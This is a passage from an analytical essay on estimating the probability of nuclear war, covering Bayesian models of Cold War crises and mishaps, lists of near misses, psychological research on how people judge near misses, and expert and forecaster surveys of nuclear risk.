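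Without the Petrov incident, Lundgren's data contain no mistakes, so the 14.6% comes entirely from the half mistake in the prior. Combining it with the 14.3% from crises gives 27% for the Cold War, or 0.7% a year.

An analyst could also argue for a higher count. If the captain of B-59 took the practice depth charges for an attack, as Orlov's account suggests, that was also a mistake in Lundgren's sense. Two mistakes would raise the chance per unit to 2.4% and the mishap risk to about 50%. Historians still disagree about both incidents, and the decision to count either one can change the mishap risk by fifteen to twenty percentage points.

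### The totals for the Cold War

If Petrov's alarm is counted as a mistake, crises and mishaps together give a 44.3% chance of nuclear war over the 44 years Lundgren assigns to the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. He calls this the incurred risk because it takes the crises and mishaps that actually happened as given.

Lundgren also calculates an expected risk, which allows for the possibility that there could have been more or fewer crises and mishaps. This matters because he assumes that pressure to launch on warning was severe from 1976 onward, while the last crisis he counts was in 1973. He estimates that a crisis as dangerous as the one over Cuba carried a 14.1% risk before 1976 and would have carried 36.9% afterward. No such crisis occurred in those later years, but including the possibility of one raises the mishap risk from 34.9% to 44.1%. His assumption about launch pressure is doubtful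 for the Soviet side if Podvig is right that Moscow had rejected launch on warning.

The expected risk includes the third route, conventional war. The political scientist Jack Levy counted nine wars between 1495 and 1945 that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers. Lundgren uses the two world wars, which began within 80 otherwise eligible years, to set a rate of 2.5% a year for a world without nuclear weapons. He then assumes that nuclear deterrence prevents an unknown share of these wars and gives that share a Jeffreys prior, which has a mean of 50%.

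Sixty-six years without a war of this kind raise the average only to 64.8%. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.5% to 99.94%, so the long peace is compatible with deterrence preventing almost every great-power war or almost none. This agrees with the difficulty Clauset and others had in finding a trend in the same wars.

Lundgren assumes that 65% of great-power wars would turn nuclear and gets a 19.2% risk from this route. Adding it to the expected risk from crises and mishaps brings the total to 60.9%, or 2.1% a year. (Spread over all 66 years, the same total is 1.4% a year.)

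Lundgren also attempts the comparison that was missing from Hellman's argument about power plants. He estimates that the expected number of conventional world wars in those 66 years would have been 1.34 without nuclear weapons, compared with 0.07 conventional world wars and 0.61 nuclear wars with them. By this estimate, the world avoided about two conventional world wars for each expected nuclear war. Lundgren calls this a bad trade, because one nuclear war might well do over five times the damage of a conventional one. The ratio depends, however, on the assumption that nuclear weapons are the only reason there was no third world war.

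### One gap and one unfinished gap

*Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves 2019) uses only two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which were 21 years apart. By 2019 another 36 years had passed without an incident that Graves considered comparable.

Those 36 years are a censored observation, which means the analyst knows only a minimum. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, so the researchers record that each one survived at least until the study ended.

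Graves does the same for nuclear incidents. If they occur at random with an average gap of *τ* years, the likelihood of a gap of 21 years is (1/*τ*)e^(−21/*τ*), and the chance that the next gap lasts more than 36 years is e^(−36/*τ*). The product is

e^(−57/τ)/τ

which is largest when *τ* is 57. The best estimate is therefore one such incident every 57 years. Updating the unfinished gap to 2026 makes it 64.

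Graves estimates the chance that an incident of this kind would start a nuclear war with a distribution that has an average of 44% and an 80% chance of lying between 30% and 60%. This is close to Kennedy's odds for Cuba, but Graves applies it to Petrov's alarm as well. When a critic called such figures "rank speculation", Graves replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible. That is a good answer to someone who wants no number at all, but it isn't a reason to choose 44% over a much lower figure such as 4%.

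Graves reports an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3% a year. Multiplying his two components, 44% and one incident every 57 years, gives a higher figure of 0.8% a year, or 27% over 40 years. The details of his calculation are in the article's online supplements.

The result also depends on the starting date. Graves starts counting at the Cuban crisis, so he has one new incident in 57 years. Starting in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, would give two incidents in 70 years and raise the annual figure from 0.8% to 1.3%. If Petrov's alarm is not comparable to Cuba, there is no completed gap between incidents. The likelihood then keeps rising as *τ* increases, so the method cannot give a finite estimate of the time between incidents.

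### Facts and choices in Lundgren's model

Lundgren presents his results as strict inferences from evidence, and the updating is indeed correct. But the inputs differ greatly in how much evidence lies behind them:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| No nuclear war in 66 years | Historical fact |
| No major military provocation in a crisis | Historical fact, under Lundgren's definition |
| Two great-power wars in 80 years | Historical fact, with a starting date he chose |
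| Eight false warnings of missile attack | Six known incidents, with Able Archer counted three times |
| Eighty ordinary mishaps | Extrapolation from Phillips's list of twenty |
| One mistake | Interpretation of Petrov's alarm |
| Weights of one-half, one and five | Choice |
| Chance that a mistake leads to war | Choice |
| Chance that a provocation (50%) or a great-power war (65%) turns nuclear | Choice |

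The facts concern how often the early steps toward war occurred, while every figure for the last step is Lundgren's own estimate. The decades without nuclear war could not be used to correct the 50% or the 65%, since no major provocation or great-power war took place, and the figures for mistakes stayed as he had set them. Only the quantities he updated fully account for the absence of nuclear war, although Lundgren writes that his estimates as a whole do.

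Baum (2018) makes a similar objection in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, writing that many of the inputs are personal estimates that are hard to assess. Baum also writes that Lundgren ignored the uncertainty in his parameters. That criticism is unfair, because Lundgren gives a 95% credible interval of 3.5% to 78.3% for the mishap risk alone and tests what happens when his assumptions change.

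In that test, he halves or doubles each of the seven factors behind the estimate for crises and mishaps. The chance of nuclear war during the Cold War falls from 44.3% to 7.3% when all seven take their optimistic values, and rises to 91.2% when all seven take their pessimistic values. The annual chance ranges from 0.2% to 5.4%.

Beard and colleagues warn that combining the extremes of several ranges overstates uncertainty, because several outliers rarely occur together. That applies to independent guesses, but one person made all seven of these and may be too pessimistic or too optimistic about all of them. A factor of two is also a narrow margin for some of the guesses, since Kennedy's odds were about 42 times Bundy's.

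Lundgren's 1.3% a year is close to Samotsvety's 1.4% and the 1.1% from the toy calculation, but this agreement is weak support for any of them. An analyst who starts with a prior in which the dangerous step happens fairly often, and then updates on several decades without a war, will usually estimate an annual risk of about one divided by the number of years without a war.

Better evidence about a few incidents would therefore help more than a longer list. If Russia opened the records of the command centers above Petrov, historians might learn whether anyone there believed the warning. That finding could change Lundgren's estimate of the mishap risk by twenty percentage points, while doubling his list of mishaps would barely change it.

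## Whether surviving a near miss shows luck or control

American officers dismissed the false attack warning of November 1979 without telling President Carter. This could mean that a safeguard worked, because the false alarm never reached the one person who could order a launch. Brezhnev, however, complained to Carter that the world could stand at the edge of a precipice without the president knowing. Lewis and colleagues write that keeping leaders uninformed may have raised the risk, but also that a delay in telling Carter may have stopped the alarm from escalating.

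Most near misses can be read as showing either luck or control, because some safeguards failed and another held. But the evidence for luck and the evidence for control are rarely equally strong. Suppose a warning system has three safeguards, and its designers expect each of the first two to miss one false alarm in 100. If those two fail independently, one false alarm in 10,000 should reach the third. Now suppose two out of 1,000 false alarms reach the third safeguard, and it stops both.

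Two in 1,000 is twenty times the expected rate, and the evidence favors this higher rate over the expected one by about sixty to one. The third safeguard's two successes are much less informative, favoring the view that it always works over the view that it works half the time by only four to one. A few near misses can therefore be strong evidence that the early safeguards are weak but little evidence about the last one, which an analyst has to judge by looking at what it was.

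### Telling a safeguard from a lucky break

A near miss is evidence of control if whatever stopped it was designed to do so, did not depend on what had already failed, and would probably work again. The fewer of these conditions hold, the more the outcome looks like luck. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, one of Lewis's coauthors, has led a project whose researchers, according to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, developed a method for finding past incidents in which factors beyond human control played a part.

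It is easy to overestimate how independent safety checks are. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. The missiles were missing for 36 hours. The team that fetched them had failed to check properly for warheads, and Lewis and colleagues report that the base did not follow a procedure requiring three more checks by three different groups. If each of those checks missed one error in ten and the checks were independent, all three would miss only one error in 1,000. But if people skip checks because everyone on the base has stopped taking them seriously, three checks may be little better than one.

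The next table applies the three conditions to five near misses from the Cold War.

| Near miss | What stopped it | Designed for this? | Independent of what had failed? | Likely to work again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False attack on American screens, 1979 | Officers checked the sensors directly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in calm periods |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Petrov's report, with higher command centers behind it | Yes | Mostly | Probably, in calm periods |
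| U-2 shot down over Cuba, 1962 | Kennedy dropped the plan to retaliate | Partly, since the decision was his | Yes | Depends on the president |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | Officers calmed the captain | Partly, if firing required their consent | No, they were under the same strain | Doubtful |
| Nuclear-armed interceptors sent to meet Maultsby's U-2, 1962 | The Soviet fighters never reached them | No | Yes | No |

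The false attack of 1979 is fairly good evidence of control, while the interceptors' escape was almost entirely luck. The other three incidents fall in between. The entries in the last column also depend on when the next incident happens because, as Bennett points out, safeguards are relaxed in a crisis. A check that works in peacetime may therefore fail when it is most needed.

### What gets an incident onto a list

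Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, has made the fullest case that the close calls were not very close. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 episodes, 12 of them technical incidents, and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Lists of close calls differ in length mostly because their compilers counted different things.

| List | Entries | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips (1998) | 20 | Mishaps that might have started an accidental nuclear war |
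| Lewis and colleagues (2014) | 13 | Cases in which misjudgment or misperception nearly led to nuclear use |
| Tertrais (2017) | 37 | Alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents |
| Bennett, deliberate use | 12 | Situations in which top leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons |
| Bennett, accidental or unauthorized use | 13 | False alarms that reached senior leaders or raised alert levels, loss of control in a coup, and nuclear-capable forces sent into a crisis |
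| Baum and colleagues (2018) | 60 | Incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war |

Even a single crisis can be counted in different ways. Lewis and colleagues give the Cuban missile crisis three entries on their list. Bennett gives it one entry on each of his lists, although he counts twelve dangerous incidents within it.

Bennett's second list also has fourteen entries, although he counts thirteen. Only seven match an episode on the Chatham House list, and that includes the October 1973 war, for which the two lists cover different events. Bennett leaves out the faulty chip of June 1980 and Petrov's alarm, though both seem to meet his definition. Lewis and colleagues leave out the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland because they exclude weapons accidents.

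These rules affect the conclusions as well as the totals. Lewis and colleagues omitted the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they were interested in human judgment and thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven that crisis more than misperception had. This is a sensible way to study judgment, but we cannot use cases chosen to show its role to estimate how often judgment, rather than a designed safeguard, prevented a war. Tertrais's list has the opposite problem. Anyone who reviews every alleged crisis will find that many were exaggerated, but the number of weak cases is not evidence of how dangerous the worst ones were.

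Bennett proposes studying "negative cases" alongside the close calls. These are situations that resemble the ones in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons, but where there is no good evidence that leaders considered it, such as Britain's war over the Falklands in 1982. Comparing the two groups could help explain what makes leaders consider nuclear use, which a list of close calls alone cannot do.

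### Secrecy and the appeal of a good story

Secrecy keeps some near misses off the lists. Governments classify records to protect their weapons, and Lewis and colleagues suspect that they also do so to avoid embarrassment. When British and French submarines built to carry nuclear missiles collided in the Atlantic in February 2009, the French defense ministry first said that its submarine had probably hit a container. Lewis and colleagues found no reported incident of near use in China, but they warn against taking this as a sign of safety.

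A country's own experts may not fill the gap. In the Nautilus Institute's *France*, Pelopidas argues that think tanks heavily dependent on state and industry money have dominated writing about French nuclear weapons for twenty years. Critics of the weapons have government backers too. Switzerland and Austria supported the Chatham House report, and Austria later helped lead the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. These ties are a reason to check the incidents themselves, though they don't settle who is right.

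The wish for a good story has the opposite effect, because people rarely retell a false alarm that officers dismissed in thirty seconds. Stories also become simpler as they spread. The Chatham House report describes 13 cases, but *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), a popular version by two of the report's co-authors, describes 12.

The war in Ukraine is a more serious example. Voice of America and other media suggested that Russian leaders had made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Perkovich (2026) concluded that most were frightening talk or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. But he also found evidence that in late September and early October 2022 Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of a nuclear weapon.

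Padding a list in this way can make the danger look smaller. Under Laplace's rule, 135 threats without nuclear use imply that each had a 1 in 137 chance of leading to nuclear use. Counting only the episode that Perkovich takes most seriously would imply a 1 in 3 chance. Neither figure is a good estimate, but an analyst who treats all 135 threats as equal will greatly underestimate the danger of that episode.

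Secrecy can also hide evidence of control, as it once hid Moscow's order restricting the battlefield weapons in Cuba. So whatever remains secret may not support the case for luck.

### Prudence by the rules or against them

Tertrais concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible, prudent and careful. Lewis and colleagues conclude that "prudent judgment" averted disaster on several occasions. The two sides largely agree about what people did, but disagree about whether their prudence was part of the system of control or made up for its failures.

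Lewis and colleagues distinguish prudence from the trained judgment that a military can teach, because prudence often meant ignoring an order or breaking a procedure. If a system survives because people break its rules, its survival is not evidence that the rules are safe, since the next officer may follow them.

The strength of this argument depends on how often people actually broke the rules. Petrov is the standard example, but if Podvig is right, the Soviet system did not depend on him alone. Kennedy departed from a plan he had agreed to, but he had the authority to do so. The officers who dismissed the American false alarms were mostly doing their jobs, although Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD during the 1979 alarm, recalled that "panic broke out".

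Disobedience can also be fairly dependable. In the mid-1970s, all but one of the Soviet missile command centers that received a false alert order ignored it. This is much better evidence than one man's decision because many crews faced the same problem. But the order was only to raise readiness, and crews might be slower to question a launch order during a crisis.

Lewis and colleagues overreach when they say it is certain that the probability of nuclear use was higher than expected, because they give no figure for either the expected or the actual probability. Their cases do show that the safeguards failed in more ways than the public knew. Tertrais's conclusion is more convincing for peacetime false alarms, where several checks usually remained, than for the Cuban missile crisis, where some outcomes depended on which aircraft met and who was standing next to a captain.

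### Waltz, Sagan and the archives

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his 1995 debate with Scott Sagan, Kenneth Waltz argues that leaders are careful with nuclear weapons because they can easily see how much they would lose in a nuclear war. If he is right, the weapons themselves make almost any leader cautious, so there is reason to expect prudence to continue even if the world is not lucky in its leaders.

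In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) uses French records of the Cuban missile crisis to challenge the assumption that the presence of nuclear weapons automatically produces the fear that is supposed to make leaders careful. He also argues that people have become overconfident about managing nuclear crises, and that this overconfidence is dangerous.

Sagan's answer to Waltz is mainly about organizations. Even if leaders are careful, the radars are maintained and the bombers loaded by large organizations with rigid routines, internal rivalries and reasons to hide mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used declassified American records to compare two theories about such organizations. One is that they can run dangerous technology with hardly any serious accidents if they put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from errors. The other, proposed by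 the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to intervene.

Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high reliability theory did.

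A backup meant to prevent false warnings could also have caused one. The US Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether the base was still there if communications failed. This helped in November 1961, when supposedly separate communication lines failed at the same time because they all ran through one relay station. But in 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed near the base, and the conventional explosives in its nuclear bombs went off. Bennett notes that a nuclear explosion there could have looked like an attack.

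Waltz's side can fairly reply that the bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, and that engineers had designed them not to. Bennett counts 36 American accidents involving nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Because a designed safeguard worked many times, this record is better evidence of control than most of the famous near misses. Even so, 36 successes are compatible with a chance of failure as high as 8% per accident, by the same one-in-twenty test used for the decades without use.

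Sagan's evidence is strongest for the early steps toward war, such as false warnings and mishandled weapons, where the archives contain many failures. Waltz's argument concerns the last step, a leader's decision to fire, where there is hardly any evidence of failure or success. Someone could accept both and conclude that near misses will keep happening and that leaders will stop nearly all of them from becoming wars. The escalation probability is the fraction they would fail to stop.

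### Experiments on how people judge near misses

Psychologists have tested how people respond when chance saves them from a disaster. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports how two groups, one of students and one of NASA employees and contractors, rated the manager of a space mission. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

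The researchers then asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone saw the same data on the chance of failure, but one group also saw a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that the danger felt smaller to people in that group, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

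Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), found that people with information about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, some bought no insurance at all. In a second experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they would evacuate before a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage. The near-miss information still had a strong effect.

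The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near misses that looked like disasters that did not occur with ones that looked like disasters that almost happened. People took more risk after the first kind, while the second kind counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

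Tertrais and Lewis present nuclear history in much the same two ways. An account describes a resilient near miss if it emphasizes the safeguard that held, and a vulnerable one if it emphasizes how little prevented war. The experiments suggest that readers would feel differently about the danger after each account, even if the facts were the same. A reader's alarm or relief is therefore poor evidence of how close an incident came to war.

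The experiments do not show that Tertrais is wrong to be reassured. Participants had information about the probability of harm, so a lucky escape gave them little reason to feel safer. Nobody knows the probability that a nuclear crisis will escalate, so surviving one is some evidence that it is low, though people can still take too much comfort from that evidence.

### How well the results hold up

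The same researchers have found the effect repeatedly. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, again told participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than people told nothing or told about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. They were more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but no more inclined to take risks.

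Evidence from real storms is weaker. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary first evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Fran.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 Florida residents in 2019 while the storm was heading toward them. Dorian then missed Florida, and 255 of the same households answered again several months later. Their average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a statistically significant but small change. Most other measures of how they saw the risk, including the perceived probability of a flood, did not change significantly.

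This only partly supports the laboratory result. Worry would probably fall after any storm passed, and de Wolf and colleagues had no comparison group that had not experienced the near miss. The stable probability estimates fit both Dillon's view that near misses change how dangerous something feels more than how likely it seems, and the simpler explanation that the near miss had little effect.

### From households to heads of state

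Of the participants, the NASA employees and contractors most resemble nuclear officials. They worked with dangerous technology and still rated a lucky manager like a successful one, so expertise alone probably does not protect officials from the error. Unlike the participants, however, leaders decide about real weapons, with advisers who may disagree and who have studied earlier crises. Dillon notes that researchers have yet to establish which interpretation a group adopts when its members have experienced different kinds of near miss.

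Governments have responded in both ways. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, as one would expect if they thought they had nearly gone to war. India and Pakistan became readier to escalate in some respects after their crises of 1999 and 2001–02. According to Lewis and colleagues, India developed plans for rapid conventional attacks, and Pakistan responded by developing a short-range nuclear missile. Both countries had also relied on American diplomacy, which neither controls, to end the crises.

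That looks like the near-miss effect, but a more ordinary explanation is that India's army had taken weeks to mobilize in the second crisis and its generals wanted to move faster next time. With so few cases, historians cannot tell whether the cause was a misjudgment of risk or a military calculation.

Governments can learn whether a safeguard works without waiting for the next alarm. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular reviews of nuclear weapons' safety, security and reliability by people independent of those who run the weapons. A review at Minot before 2007 might have found that crews were skipping their checks. The network also wants governments to be more open about their safeguards, but the reviews would be internal, so outsiders would still depend on what each government chose to publish.

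## What experts and forecasters estimate

In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. The other 78% expected no use, up from 52% a year earlier.

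The 22% is the share of respondents who predicted nuclear use, not a probability. Someone who thinks the chance of nuclear use is 40% will still predict that it won't happen. If respondents predicted use whenever they thought it more likely than not, their average probability could be anywhere from 11% to 61%, which over ten years is 1.2% to 9% a year.

Since the previous survey, the share of respondents who expected Russia to use a nuclear weapon fell from 26% to 15%, and the share for North Korea fell from 24% to 10%, while the share for the United States rose from 5% to 8%. One more year without nuclear use hardly affects an estimate based on the record, so respondents were probably reacting to the news. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) explains that respondents come from the council's own network and that some questions differ slightly from year to year, so some of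 the change may also come from the survey itself.

Experts who considered only the war in Ukraine were about as doubtful that nuclear weapons would be used. In the Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *The nuclear factor in the Russian-Ukrainian war* (2025), a Ukrainian survey of 25 foreign policy experts, 20 thought Russian nuclear use against Ukraine unlikely or impossible and five thought it likely.

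A recent publication may still contain old forecasts. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war, followed by famine, as a possible cause of human extinction this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission had no historical record to model, so it took its odds of catastrophe from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

### Making a forecast without feedback

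Forecasters estimate the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. They usually start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust for present conditions. Organizers often recruit superforecasters, people who outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier tournaments. The organizers usually report the median forecast, which a few extreme answers cannot change much.

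Forecasters who work on ordinary political questions soon find out whether they were right and can correct their habits, but nuclear forecasters almost never can. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, asked whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. None did. Anyone who answered 1% had given that outcome a 99% chance, and anyone who answered 3% had given it a 97% chance, so the result gives almost no reason to trust one of them more than the other.

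How forecasts are combined matters when they are small and far apart. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London would kill a given person in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives their lowest answer as 0.000000005% and their highest as 0.02%. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 0.01%. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.00001%, a thousand times lower.

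### What each question counts

The best-known estimates concern very different events. Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey asked about a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, which could be a single terrorist bomb. The forecasting group Samotsvety considered a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, which asked about nuclear weapons killing at least ten million people before 2045. The 2022 tournament used a threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

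If the probability over *n* years is *P* and the risk is constant, the annual probability is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

This conversion is reasonable for forecasts that cover decades, but less so for a forecast made during a crisis, when the next month may be much more dangerous than the rest of the year. The table lists events roughly from least to most destructive. Most of the earlier surveys come from a list that Williams and colleagues compiled.

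| Who answered | Event | Forecast | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 (Lugar) | Nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| Samotsvety, March 2022 | Russia-NATO nuclear exchange that kills someone | 0.067% in a month | 0.8% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Ten million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
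| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Ten million deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than World War II within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 tournament | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Lugar's experts estimated the chance of any nuclear attack, while the 2024 experts estimated the chance of one that kills ten million people. Their estimates differ ninefold, but both could be right if about one nuclear attack in nine killed that many.

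Other differences come from how researchers summarize the answers. In Lugar's survey, the median answer was 20% over ten years, but the most common answer was 5%, or 0.5% a year. For the 2015 survey, Williams and colleagues give 5% in their text but 6.8% by 2030 in their table. Using the table's figure would more than double the annual estimate.

Superforecasters in 2024 put the annual probability of a nuclear war that kills ten million people at 0.05%, the same probability that superforecasters in 2022 gave to one that kills about 800 million. A war between India and Pakistan could kill ten million people without killing 800 million, so the smaller catastrophe should be noticeably more likely. The two panels were not identical and opinions may have changed between the two years, but the match suggests that forecasters find it hard to tell one very small probability from another.

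### A forecast for London and its critic

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Samotsvety published an estimate of the chance that a nuclear strike would kill a resident of London, and advised against leaving major cities. Scoblic, a nuclear policy researcher and former deputy staff director of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, replied with his own estimate so that readers could see exactly where he and Samotsvety disagreed.

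| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia-NATO nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London is hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| An informed resident fails to leave in time, if London is hit | 25% | 70% |
| A person in central London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within the month | 24 in a million | 355 in a million |

Scoblic's estimate is about fifteen times higher than Samotsvety's, but their probabilities that a nuclear exchange would begin differ by only a factor of 1.5. Most of the gap comes from what they expect to happen afterward. Samotsvety thought leaders could probably stop the fighting from spreading, which would spare London or at least give people time to leave. Scoblic pointed out that strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War with hardly any data, and that Russian and American plans both target command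 centers, which makes a capital a likely target.

Samotsvety and Scoblic also started from the same baseline, another analyst's estimate of 0.38% a year for a US-Russian nuclear exchange. Samotsvety lowered it for peacetime because of new ways to de-escalate and lessons learned from close calls. Scoblic raised it to 0.65%, arguing that the group's example of a new method, the hotline, dates from 1963 and that most of the treaties that once made each side's forces predictable had collapsed. He added that the lessons historians draw from a close call do little good unless the two presidents who can order a launch have learned them too.

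Scoblic was right about the hotline, and his doubts about the downward adjustment are persuasive. His own numbers are less well supported. He put the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO in the next year at 5%, and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%, which gives 1.25% a year. The 25% combines his judgment with an informal poll of experts whose answers varied widely, and he asked readers to treat it with caution.

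Another group of forecasters, in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. They thought the most likely cause of nuclear escalation was an accident or false alarm. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear test at about 7%, reasoning that a test could frighten the West with less risk of retaliation.

### The estimates of autumn 2022

Published estimates rose sharply as Russian forces lost ground in Ukraine in autumn 2022. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary written soon after the October attack on the Kerch Bridge, cites estimates of 10% to 20%, 16.8%, and 20% to 25%. These apply to one war at one moment and should not be converted into annual rates for nuclear war in general.

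In the highest estimate, reported by the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) gives the condition as a Ukrainian threat to Crimea. If the chance of an encirclement was one in ten, the risk of nuclear use from this scenario was 5%. Russia withdrew from Kherson before any encirclement, so the 50% estimate was never tested.

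Even the unconditional forecasts are hard to grade. Suppose one analyst had given Russian nuclear use a 20% chance and another 2%. The outcome, no nuclear use, was only about 1.2 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first (98% versus 80%).

Brookings offers a reason to think the estimates were too high. Russian leaders wanted their threats heard, while both governments kept much of their effort to avoid nuclear use private. An analyst who raises an estimate after every threat without knowing about the private efforts will overestimate the risk. This explanation is plausible for commentators, but less so for intelligence agencies, which see some of what the public does not.

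### The forecast for 2045

The 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risks, gives the clearest picture of what experts believe and why. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median estimate of the probability that nuclear war would kill ten million people before 2045 was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

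Participants also forecast events that could lead to a catastrophe. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk, from 5% to 10%. Multiplying 25% by 10% gives 2.5%, so about half the total risk lies in futures that include such an invasion. If 2030 arrives without one, an expert with these views should lower the estimate for 2045 to about 3.3%. War between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the median expert gave it only a 5% chance, so it accounts for about 15% of the total. (These sums combine medians from different people and are only approximate.)

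Forecasts of events that could lead to nuclear war can provide some of the missing feedback. By 2030, for example, researchers will know whether China has invaded Taiwan and can see who forecast it better. Some forecasters already concentrate on early steps during a crisis. According to the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, one group produced forecasts on India and Pakistan, and on Israel and Iran, within 12 hours. Checking such forecasts is like learning about the Concorde's safety from its burst tires. It can show who understands the early steps toward nuclear war, but a person who is good at predicting invasions may know little about what a leader would do after one.

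Participants also estimated how much six policies would reduce the risk. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut it by 25%, and that national reviews of safeguards against accidental use would cut it by 20%. Although the two groups' estimates of the risk itself differed fivefold, they expected similar reductions from all six policies together, 50% for experts and 42% for superforecasters.

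### Twenty orders of magnitude

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, tested how far experts agree when they all consider the same crisis. In 2024 it held three workshops with 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, one each on North Korea, Russia and China. Participants read four invented crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each of these levels to the next:

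1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary strikes a US state with nuclear weapons.

Participants could also add routes that skipped levels. In one of the China scenarios, their estimates for the fifth level differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, the average wait for a nuclear strike on a US state would be eleven seconds under one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under another's.

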